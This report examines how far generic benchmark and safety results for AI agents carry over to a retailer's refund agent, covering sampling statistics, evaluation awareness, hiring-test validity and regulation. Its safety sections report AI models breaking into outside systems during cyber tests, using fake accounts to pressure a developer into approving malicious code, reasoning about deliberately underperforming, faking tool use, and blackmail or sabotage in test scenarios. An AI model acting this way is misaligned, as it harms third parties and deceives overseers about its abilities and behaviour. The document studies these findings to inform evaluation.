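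*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) tested such an estimator on ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers made the rated sample differ from the target population in both who rated and what they rated, and let some raters drop out. Averaged over the tests on each dataset, the estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% to 100% of the time, while those of PPI++ contained it at most 3% of the time. This shows that PPI++, the simpler method, can fail badly when the rated sample isn't random. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since the researchers created the bias themselves and GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in one of the three datasets.

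The doubly robust method still assumes that similar cases would get the same verdict in both samples, given the recorded characteristics of the rater and the conversation. The retailer needed much the same assumption to reweight the benchmark. If staff avoid checking conversations with angry customers and nobody records which customers were angry, weighting cannot correct the result. Drawing cases at random is simpler and safer, and the retailer should do so because it controls its own queue.

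The retailer should also avoid using early results to decide which conversations to check next, such as checking more refunds after a morning of poor results. Most of these methods assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although recent extensions relax this assumption.

Replacing the agent can invalidate an old correction even if the requests stay the same. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan corrected a cheap grader, GPT-4.1 nano, using its errors on one version of a chatbot, then applied the correction to other versions. It worked for a larger model and for a different prompt, but for a version told to give poor answers, the corrected scores were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking 50 to 200 responses from each new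 version before reusing a correction. Their reference verdicts came from GPT-5, not people, so the study doesn't show how often a correction fails when judged against human verdicts.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the better choice when the share of positive cases differs between the checked sample and the target, because it requires only that the grader's two error rates stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan varied that share in the sample while keeping the target fixed. When it was 30% or 70% instead of about 50%, their own method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point. A retailer that has to use checks from a quiet month to estimate performance during the Christmas rush, when more refunds go wrong, might reasonably accept Rogan–Gladen's wider margin of error.

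### How many local cases are enough

For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error from n independent random cases is about 0.98/√n. The margin is about 14 percentage points with 50 cases, 7 with 200, and 3.5 with 800, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

Results for each kind of request are less precise. A random 200 would include about 40 simple requests, and if the agent succeeds on 34 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. That range comes from the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for pass/fail samples of fewer than 100:

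(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96. The Wilson interval is particularly useful when every attempt succeeds. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the usual formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, because most versions were too narrow in simulations with fewer than 100 cases.

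Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. If the agent's true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when q is about 1%, so 300 cases without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A retailer with 10,000 refunds a month could still have about 100 such failures a month. The retailer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

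All these figures assume independent cases. If the retailer runs 40 requests five times each, it has 200 attempts but only 40 different requests, and an agent that misreads a request once will probably misread it again. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per request and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same request. With ρ = 0.6, the 200 attempts are worth about 59 independent ones, and the margin is 13 points instead of 7. For rare failures the loss can be greater. If 300 clean attempts consist of 30 requests run ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the request, the upper bound is nearly 10%, not 1%. The repeats do show how consistent the agent is, but they can't show how it handles requests it never received.

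Different requests can also be related. Fifty complaints about the same faulty kettle may all depend on one policy rule, and every conversation during an outage of the order system may fail for the same reason. The retailer should spread its sample over several weeks and treat each group of related conversations as one unit when it calculates the margin. Landesberg and Narayan similarly resample whole prompts instead of individual responses.

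The retailer can stop sampling when every success rate within the margin would lead to the same decision. In the staffing example's moderate check, reviewers spend two minutes per refund, catch 80% of the failures and need ten minutes to repair each one. At the benchmark's 75.5% success rate, a refund would take 4.0 minutes of staff time, half the eight minutes it takes without the agent. At the corrected estimate of 46%, it takes 6.3 minutes, and customers end up with 11 wrong refunds in every 100 instead of 5. Within six points either side of that estimate, the time ranges from 5.8 to 6.8 minutes, so the agent saves some time but less than half. If the retailer needs to halve its staff time, another thousand checks are very unlikely to change its decision.

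## Judge whether safety results carry over

The staffing estimate counts every wrong refund as ten minutes of repair work, but some mistakes do far more damage. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent can fail by making a small syntax error or by deleting a branch of a project's code, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

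The retailer therefore needs to know how often the agent does something harmful, and a generic test is a worse guide to that than to the success rate. If an agent passes 98 of 115 tasks, the retailer can look at the 17 failures to see which kinds of request cause trouble, then reweight the results to match its own mix of requests. But the agent will often do no serious harm in a test of that size, which leaves nothing to reweight. The rate of harm also depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do, and the retailer may give it very different permissions from those in the test.

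### How a small rate adds up

Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action, such as sending a refund to a stranger's card, once in every 100,000 actions. If every action carries the same risk q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in n actions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In a shop with 10,000 refunds a month and 12 actions per refund, the agent takes 120,000 actions a month. The shop can expect 1.2 harmful actions a month and has a 70% chance of at least one. On the benchmark's 115 tasks, the same agent would take about 1,380 actions and have a 1.4% chance of at least one harmful action.

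For a 95% chance of a year without harm, the shop would need an agent that causes harm in no more than about one in 28 million actions. No retailer could afford a test large enough to demonstrate that, since even 3,000 cases without a failure only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, and a trial period without harmful actions is much weaker evidence of safety when failures can share a cause. Harmful actions might come in batches of 20, for example if customers share a phrase that fools the agent. The average would still be 1.2 a month, but about 94% of months would have none, and a month with any would typically have 20. The shop would then have an 84% chance of seeing no harmful actions in its first three months, compared with 3% if they were independent.

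### Harm depends on what the agent can reach

An agent can cause a particular harm only if it gets the opportunity, so the rate of harm is the chance of an opportunity multiplied by the chance that the agent takes it. Two sets of incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much the chance of an opportunity can matter.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as severe, which puts the rate at about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

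The second set comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, 95% interval 11% to 35%).

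The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. They cover different models, and "beyond the intended scope" is a broader category than a break-in, but most of the difference is presumably because few of the 481 million transcripts involved a hacking task with a working internet connection, whereas all of AISI's runs did. Neither rate can be used to forecast how a refund agent will behave. When a vendor reports a low rate of harm, the retailer should ask how many of the attempts gave the agent a chance to cause harm.

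It should also ask how the vendor searched for incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, missing the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The larger search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a method that catches only about half of such cases could also find all four.

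Safeguards outside the model change the rate too. Both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers get direct access to it. A safety result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

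Tools that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Creating an account, proposing a change to a project and commenting on it are ordinary online actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A refund agent that can look up any customer and also send email might send one customer's address to another by mistake. That mistake can't happen in a test that includes only the lookup tool. An agent with 12 tools has 66 possible pairs and 220 sets of three, so nobody will test every combination, but the retailer can pick out the few that combine access to private data or money with a way to send it somewhere. Security tests tailored to a particular agent can also find weaknesses that generic ones miss.

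### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. That assumption is risky because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. An agent might behave well because it has noticed the test, and then behave differently in the shop.

Recent measurements suggest that this awareness is common and growing. Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read some of the model's internal states. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the audited model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus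 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection matters because 43% is compatible with very different levels of risk. Imagine 1,000 audits with one harmful act, and awareness in 430 of them. If awareness strikes at random and always prevents harm, the one harmful act came from the other 570 audits, and the true rate is about 1.8 per 1,000 instead of 1. That would hardly change anyone's decision. But if the model notices exactly those tests that offer a strong temptation, the 430 audits say nothing about what it would do when it thought the temptation was real. In the worst case it would have caused harm in all of them.

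Awareness can also distort tests of ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer wrongly. On another occasion, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A grader that saw only the answer could not have known that o3 had considered underperforming. These are single cases, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

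Even specialists with full transcripts can disagree about whether a model behaved well because it was aware of being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested in the follow-up to the cybersecurity incident, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested. The answer matters to a buyer because only an improvement from training would be likely to last in deployment.

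A model can make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulated one. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation. According to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. For a deployer, the misconfiguration is only part of the problem, because companies often misconfigure systems, and an agent that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real will sometimes be wrong about whether they are. The retailer makes this mistake more likely if it leaves words such as "test"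 or "sandbox" in its live order system.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations. It removes identifying details, cuts off the old model's final reply and has a new model write that reply instead. The requests are as untidy as those the new model would get after release, so they contain fewer clues that someone wrote them as a test.

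In December 2025 OpenAI described a problem that such a test could have caught before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, because a fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the tool. Evaluators would be unlikely to write a test for this behaviour in advance. Replayed conversations can reveal it even if nobody predicted it, although someone still has to recognise it in the replies.

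Replayed conversations come from people using an older model, so they can't include what users will attempt once a more capable one is available. Replays are also a poor way to look for very rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a replay of 10,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step can depend on how another system responds. When an agent issues a refund, for example, someone has to simulate the payment system, and an unrealistic simulation may again reveal that the interaction is a test.

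### When training improves only the test

A good safety score may also fail to carry over because the developer trained the model on situations very like the test's. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across the three scenarios.

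Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples in which the agent resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate to 15%, a surprisingly small drop. When the examples also included the agent's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The researchers note that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

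Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two production models trained on these artificial scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The same experiments also gave the best evidence that safe behaviour can carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained another version of the model on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations involved no tools and no temptation for the model itself, yet the misbehaviour rate on the original test fell just as far, with about one twenty-eighth of the training data. This version also did better on the separate audits. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor for results on tests that look nothing like the training data, and give those more weight than a near-zero misbehaviour rate on a well-known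 scenario.

The vendor may not have a convincing answer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks.

Two smaller findings from Kutasov and colleagues apply to a shop. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat without tools. This was enough when people mainly chatted with models, but not once the models acted as agents, so good behaviour in a chat test is weak evidence about an agent that can move money. Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which matters because many companies give their customer-service agent its own name. The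 model is old and the scenario didn't involve refunds, but running safety tests with the deployed agent's name and instructions takes no extra work.

### Dangers a retailer could not test for

Generic safety tests are still needed because they cover dangers that a single deployer might not think of. A retailer writing its own tests would check for improper refunds and leaked addresses, but probably not for an agent that invents several people to pressure a stranger. Before August 2026, most safety researchers might have left that out too.

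Other dangers are obvious, but a retailer can't test for them itself. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Such testing takes rare expertise, and it would be reckless for a retailer to attempt it. Measuring awareness from a model's internal states requires access that customers don't have. Even the search for break-ins required Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged.

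Developers can also test the system with its safeguards removed. The result overstates the danger of the product on sale, but a buyer can use it to see what the safeguards prevent, and therefore how much harm could follow if one failed.

A bad result on a generic safety test is much more informative than a clean one, which has the limits described above. A single confirmed incident proves that a model can behave in a certain way, whatever the size of the test. Kirgis and colleagues similarly note that when people read transcripts to find dangerous actions, a handful of real cases may be enough evidence, so the search should above all avoid missing them. The retailer can reasonably reject an agent for misbehaving in a generic safety test, provided the shop would give it a similar opportunity to do so, but shouldn't approve one only because it passed.

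### Judging risk from several kinds of evidence

No single test can establish that an agent is safe, so developers now argue for safety using several kinds of evidence. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In one part, it argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. Anthropic had previously called this risk very low, but raised its estimate because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

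Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For the second claim, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

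Four kinds of evidence provide less assurance if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a severe problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1%. If they share a weakness, that chance could be close to 30%. Evaluation awareness is an obvious possible shared weakness, at least for evidence from observing models' behavior, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may be more common than the company believes.

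METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on evidence that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

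The review relies on informed judgement and adds no new measurements. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review also assessed catastrophic risk, so a retailer can't use a verdict of "low" to judge the risk of improper refunds.

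How METR reached its verdict is more useful to the retailer than the verdict. An agent may be safe because it can't do the harm, because it isn't inclined to, or because someone would stop it in time. METR relied mostly on the first reason, which is less reassuring for Anthropic with each more capable model. The retailer is in a better position because it can limit what its agent can do by restricting permissions, and those limits stay in place when the vendor upgrades the model.

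For example, the refund function could block payments to any card other than the one used for the order, and payments larger than the customer spent. As long as the code works as described, the agent then can't send money to a stranger or refund double the price, whatever it intends and whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Capping each refund at $200 would limit the expected loss from the remaining improper refunds in the earlier example to at most $240 a month. A cap on single refunds does little if hundreds of customers learn the same trick in one afternoon, so the shop also needs a limit on the total the agent can pay out in a day.

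## Weigh generic testing against deployment-specific testing

Hard-coded limits protect the retailer from the worst refunds, but the retailer still has to decide how much of its own testing to pay for. A local test wastes staff time if the public results would have led to the same decision, but skipping it can be expensive if the test would have changed that decision.

### The case for shared tests

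A buyer can compare two agents' scores only if both agents attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. If five vendors each report how well their agent did for a different customer, the buyer learns little about which agent is best. Governments also need comparable results. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and calls for standardised, transparent and reproducible safety assessments. Comparable scores can be irrelevant to the buyer, which limits their use, but the buyer can still use them to draw up a shortlist or to detect that a new version of a model has got worse.

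Retailers can also save grading time by sharing a test. In the earlier example, grading three agents on 100 requests each took about 54 hours. If 1,000 retailers each did the same, they would spend about 54,000 hours, or 30 working years. A common test could take a tenth of that time and still be graded much more carefully. Tabassi and colleagues note that field tests and specialised benchmarks can be so expensive that only some organisations can run them. Sharing a test saves this work only if retailers can use the results to answer their own question, which is more likely with a test built around one trade or one widely used order system than with a test of customer service in general.

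Outsiders can check a public test. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because they could read the tasks and the agents' records. A private test with the same faults might mislead its owner for years. But publishing the tasks lets developers train on them, which shortens the test's useful life. Test makers can prevent some of this training by keeping part of the test secret and showing it only to independent auditors.

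Large samples are another advantage. Anthropic found four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, and a retailer grading 200 refunds would almost certainly have found none.

Finally, a developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone knows how customers will use it. This is a very good argument for developers to run generic tests, but it is weaker evidence that a buyer can rely on the results.

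### The case for local tests

The main argument for deployment-specific testing is that an agent's performance depends on its setting. Tabassi and colleagues write that performance varies heavily with the field of work, the users and the environment. They want controlled pilots, deliberate attacks on the agent and monitored trials with real users, followed by monitoring after release.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) applies the argument to coding agents. SWE-bench doesn't include a company's private code library, its coding conventions, the instruction files that steer its agent, or a dozen extensions taking up space in the model's context. A model with a lower SWE-bench score might do better there because it handles long contexts and many tools well.

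The evidence supports a moderate version of this argument. In *RealSWE*, for example, realistic requests lowered success modestly and hardly changed the models' ranking. Microsoft goes further, claiming that if a benchmark didn't test a use case, its score "carries no information about it". That can't be right, and Microsoft recommends in the same article using benchmarks to eliminate weak models, which makes sense only if the scores carry some information.

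A second argument is that developers train for public tests. High scores win customers, so developers study what makes the tasks hard, train on similar ones and fine-tune models on the same format. Public code from the benchmark's projects also ends up in the training data. Microsoft concludes that scores rise faster than usefulness, but illustrates this with a sketch, not data. METR's evidence on how maintainers' verdicts have changed over time supports the same conclusion, but it is weak. Such training also distorts the ranking if some developers do more of it than others.

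The third argument, that the same error costs different buyers different amounts, is the hardest to dispute. No single score can suit both a shop that loses $400 on a wrong refund and one that loses $10. Test makers could reduce the problem by publishing how often each kind of error occurs, so that buyers could weight each kind by what it costs them. But buyers would still need to know whether those errors are equally common in their own deployments.

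A local test can also mislead, most obviously when it is too small. Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten scenarios. Suppose one model's true success rate is ten points higher than another's, and their outcomes differ on 26% of scenarios, as in Liu and Han's tests. In a single run of ten scenarios, the better model would win only 62% of the time. The two would tie 21% of the time, and the worse model would win 16% of the time. Ten scenarios are enough to reveal a basic problem, such as an agent being unable to log in to the order system, but too few to choose between two good agents.

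The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's results really vary between settings or only appear to because local tests are small. Psychologists who study hiring argued about almost the same question for decades.

### The precedent of testing job applicants

An employer who tests applicants cares about the test's predictive validity, which psychologists in this field express as a correlation and usually call "validity". When researchers measured validity at different companies, the results varied widely, even for the same kind of test and apparently identical jobs. Most concluded that validity was specific to the situation. They reasoned that jobs with the same title must differ in ways observers couldn't see, so an employer had to validate a test anew for each job and site. This was the predominant view for more than 50 years, according to *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*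 (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993).

In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter proposed that most of the variation was an artefact of the studies. Their main suspect was sampling error. If the true correlation is ρ and a study covers N workers, the observed correlation varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about

(1 − ρ²)/√(N − 1)

In the 1993 data, one set of 57 studies examined tests of general mental ability for typists and similar workers, with an average of about 65 workers per study. A typical observed correlation in this literature is 0.20. For studies of that size, sampling error gives the observed correlations a standard deviation of 0.12, so 95% of studies would report a correlation between about -0.04 and 0.44 even if the test worked equally well everywhere. Only about 36% would find a statistically significant result. An employer reading these studies would think the test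 worked at some sites and failed at most.

If real differences between sites cause the variation in results, repeated studies at a single site should agree, but if sampling error causes it, they should vary about as much as studies at different sites. Schmidt and colleagues report that two studies checked this and found that results varied as much within a site as they usually do between sites.

Their own analysis used about 1,600 correlations from studies of clerical workers between the 1920s and the 1970s. Sampling error and other artefacts explained an average of 70% of the variation under the standard method and 82% after they improved it. They inferred that the rest probably came from artefacts they couldn't correct for, such as errors in the original data. However, Schmitt (1984) reviewed published studies and found that much of the variation remained after correcting for sample size.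 In the 1993 analysis, too, artefacts explained only 33% of the variation for tests of typing, dictation and similar tasks, which most resemble the job itself.

### Lower estimates, and a wide spread

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why they had lowered many accepted estimates of validity the year before. The earlier estimates had overcorrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, the correlation between scores and job performance will look weaker among its workers than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. They generally based the size of that adjustment on studies that had tested applicants before hiring. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired using that test. Applying the same large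 adjustment to those studies made the tests look better than they were.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Validity that 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Questions about past experience, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
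| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |

The methods that best predict job performance are mostly specific to the job, and even a little tailoring can help. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* explains that personality questionnaires predict performance better when the questions are about behavior at work. For emotional stability, the estimated validity rises from 0.09 to 0.23.

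The range in the last column matters as much as the average. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the scored questions about past experience, which have a slightly lower average but a higher low end. They also think a local study is still valuable even when a summary of many studies exists. They report that practitioners were relieved by the new figures because their own local studies had never matched the old ones.

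Critics have replied that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think a large effect is implausible in most of the studies. The lower estimates don't support the old belief that a test must be validated at each site, because small studies are as noisy as Schmidt and Hunter said. A mental ability test has some value almost everywhere, but an employer can't assume it will have the average value.

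### When an employer could borrow evidence

US regulators took a middle position in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted. Under these guidelines, an employer should validate a test if it has an adverse impact on applicants of some race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies usually infer adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

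Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer may use someone else's study only if it clearly shows the test to be valid and workers in the job studied perform substantially the same major work behaviours as workers in the employer's job. If some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly, the employer must instead run its own study or change its procedure. A company with many sites can use one study for all of them unless differences between the sites are likely to have that effect.

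Two other rules also suit agents well. Evidence that justifies using a test to screen people out might not be enough to justify using it to rank them. An employer is also allowed to keep using a test already supported by substantial evidence while it runs a study to complete that evidence.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. It also considers their rules on validation studies unlawful, and would presume that selection tests are job-related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to propose rescinding the Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The federal Office of Personnel Management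 removed references to them from its own regulations effective July 31, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical impact on private employers as limited. Because the dispute is about discrimination law, a buyer of agents can still use the Guidelines' conditions for borrowing evidence as a sensible checklist.

### Where the comparison with agents holds and fails

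The warning about small samples applies directly. If an agent succeeds on 14 of 20 refunds in one shop and 10 of 20 in another, its true success rate may be the same in both. The similarity condition also applies. A retailer can rely on another shop's results with some confidence if the agent takes the same actions, under similar rules, through the same order system.

But the evidence that made borrowing reasonable for employers doesn't yet exist for agents. Schmidt and Hunter's method starts from the spread of results across many settings, then combines it with whatever local data the employer has. Suppose the retailer's reweighted benchmark forecast is 59%, and 50 local requests give a success rate of 46% with a standard error of 7 points. If such forecasts typically miss by s points in either direction, the local result should get a weight of

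s²/(s² + 7²)

With s = 3, the combined estimate is 57%, and the retailer should mostly trust the forecast. With s = 10 it is 50%, and with s = 30 it is 47%. Nobody seems to have published a value of s for customer-service agents. Estimating it would require comparing forecasts with results in dozens of shops, and vendors probably have the data.

The comparison also fails because an employer hires many people, while the retailer buys one agent to handle every refund. A test with a validity of 0.31 will often be wrong about a single applicant, but using it to hire 100 clerks raises their average quality. The retailer has no other agents to offset a bad choice.

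Agents are easier to try out than job applicants. An employer can't ask each applicant to do 200 days of work before hiring, but the retailer can give an agent 200 past requests in an afternoon. The shortage of data that made local studies so misleading for employers is therefore a much smaller problem when measuring one agent's success rate. It is a bigger problem when checking whether a benchmark predicts local performance, because a retailer that tries three agents has only three pairs of scores to correlate.

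Evidence about agents also goes out of date faster than evidence about workers, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, while a worker's abilities stay fairly stable. This applies whether a buyer took the evidence from elsewhere or gathered it locally.

### What current rules ask of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act divides testing roughly along the lines argued above. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce serious risks. Developers of general-purpose models must also tell companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do. These duties have applied since August 2025.

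For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, the Act requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance for its intended use. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Its data must take account of where and under what circumstances customers will use the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and, where it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and representative. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for screening applicants can itself become the provider, with all the provider's duties.

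Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, so a company buying a system for one of those uses should confirm which date now applies. An ordinary refund agent is normally outside the high-risk category, so the retailer largely decides how much to test it.

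Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its 2023 risk framework recommends that organisations demonstrate performance under conditions similar to the deployment's and document how far results generalise. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated tests of language models recommends defining the evaluation's objective before choosing a benchmark. Its February 2026 report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Evaluators who follow either document still need to check whether the retailer's requests belong to that wider population.

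### Choose how much to test locally

The retailer can decide how much to spend by estimating what it would lose by relying on generic evidence alone:

loss = P × Δ × V × T × C

P is the chance that the generic evidence is seriously wrong about this deployment, and Δ is the number of extra failures per request if it is. Both depend on how similar the generic test setting is to the deployment. V is the number of requests per day, T is the number of days before someone notices the problem and can reverse the decision, and C is the cost of each failure.

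Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that its forecast is 13 points too high. It handles 330 refunds a day, would notice the problem within ten days, and needs ten minutes to repair each failure. The expected extra repair time is 0.5 × 0.13 × 330 × 10 × 10 minutes, or about 36 hours. Grading 200 local requests at 10.8 minutes each also takes 36 hours. If only staff time is at stake, the retailer should spend roughly 36 hours at most on testing, because no test prevents all the extra repairs. More testing would be justified if failures also sent money to the wrong people.

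The answer depends heavily on the circumstances. If the vendor has good results from several shops with the same order system and similar rules, P might fall to 10% and the expected loss to about seven hours, which is enough time to grade 40 requests. Being able to reverse the decision easily offers little protection if nobody checks the agent's work after launch. If the problem then lasts 60 days, the loss rises to more than 200 hours.

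An agent that sorts the retailer's incoming email into folders for staff might be a low-stakes use. Suppose it handles 300 messages a day, and staff can move a misfiled message in half a minute. If there is a 30% chance that it makes 20 extra errors per 100 messages, and staff would take five days to notice, the expected loss is 45 minutes of staff time. The retailer can choose an agent from the public ranking, skim its first 40 decisions and switch it on. The one exception is messages where a delay could be dangerous, such as a report that a kettle has caught fire. A simple rule can copy those to a person, whatever the agent decides.

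Screening job applications is a high-stakes use, and the formula works better here if it counts people instead of minutes. Suppose a company receives 100 applications every working day, and there is a 30% chance that the agent wrongly rejects an extra five qualified people per 100 applications compared with its generic results. The company rarely learns that it rejected someone qualified, so the error could easily last a year. Over 250 working days, the expected number of extra wrongful rejections is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 × 250, or 375, and switching the agent off afterwards wouldn't give those people the jobs they missed.

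A generic score is therefore only a reason to consider such an agent. Before using it, the company should ask trained reviewers to judge several hundred past applications without seeing the agent's verdicts, then compare the two sets of judgments. It should do this separately for jobs with different requirements. It also needs enough cases to compare groups of applicants. If the agent passes 40% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is below the four-fifths threshold, but the company would need about 350 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

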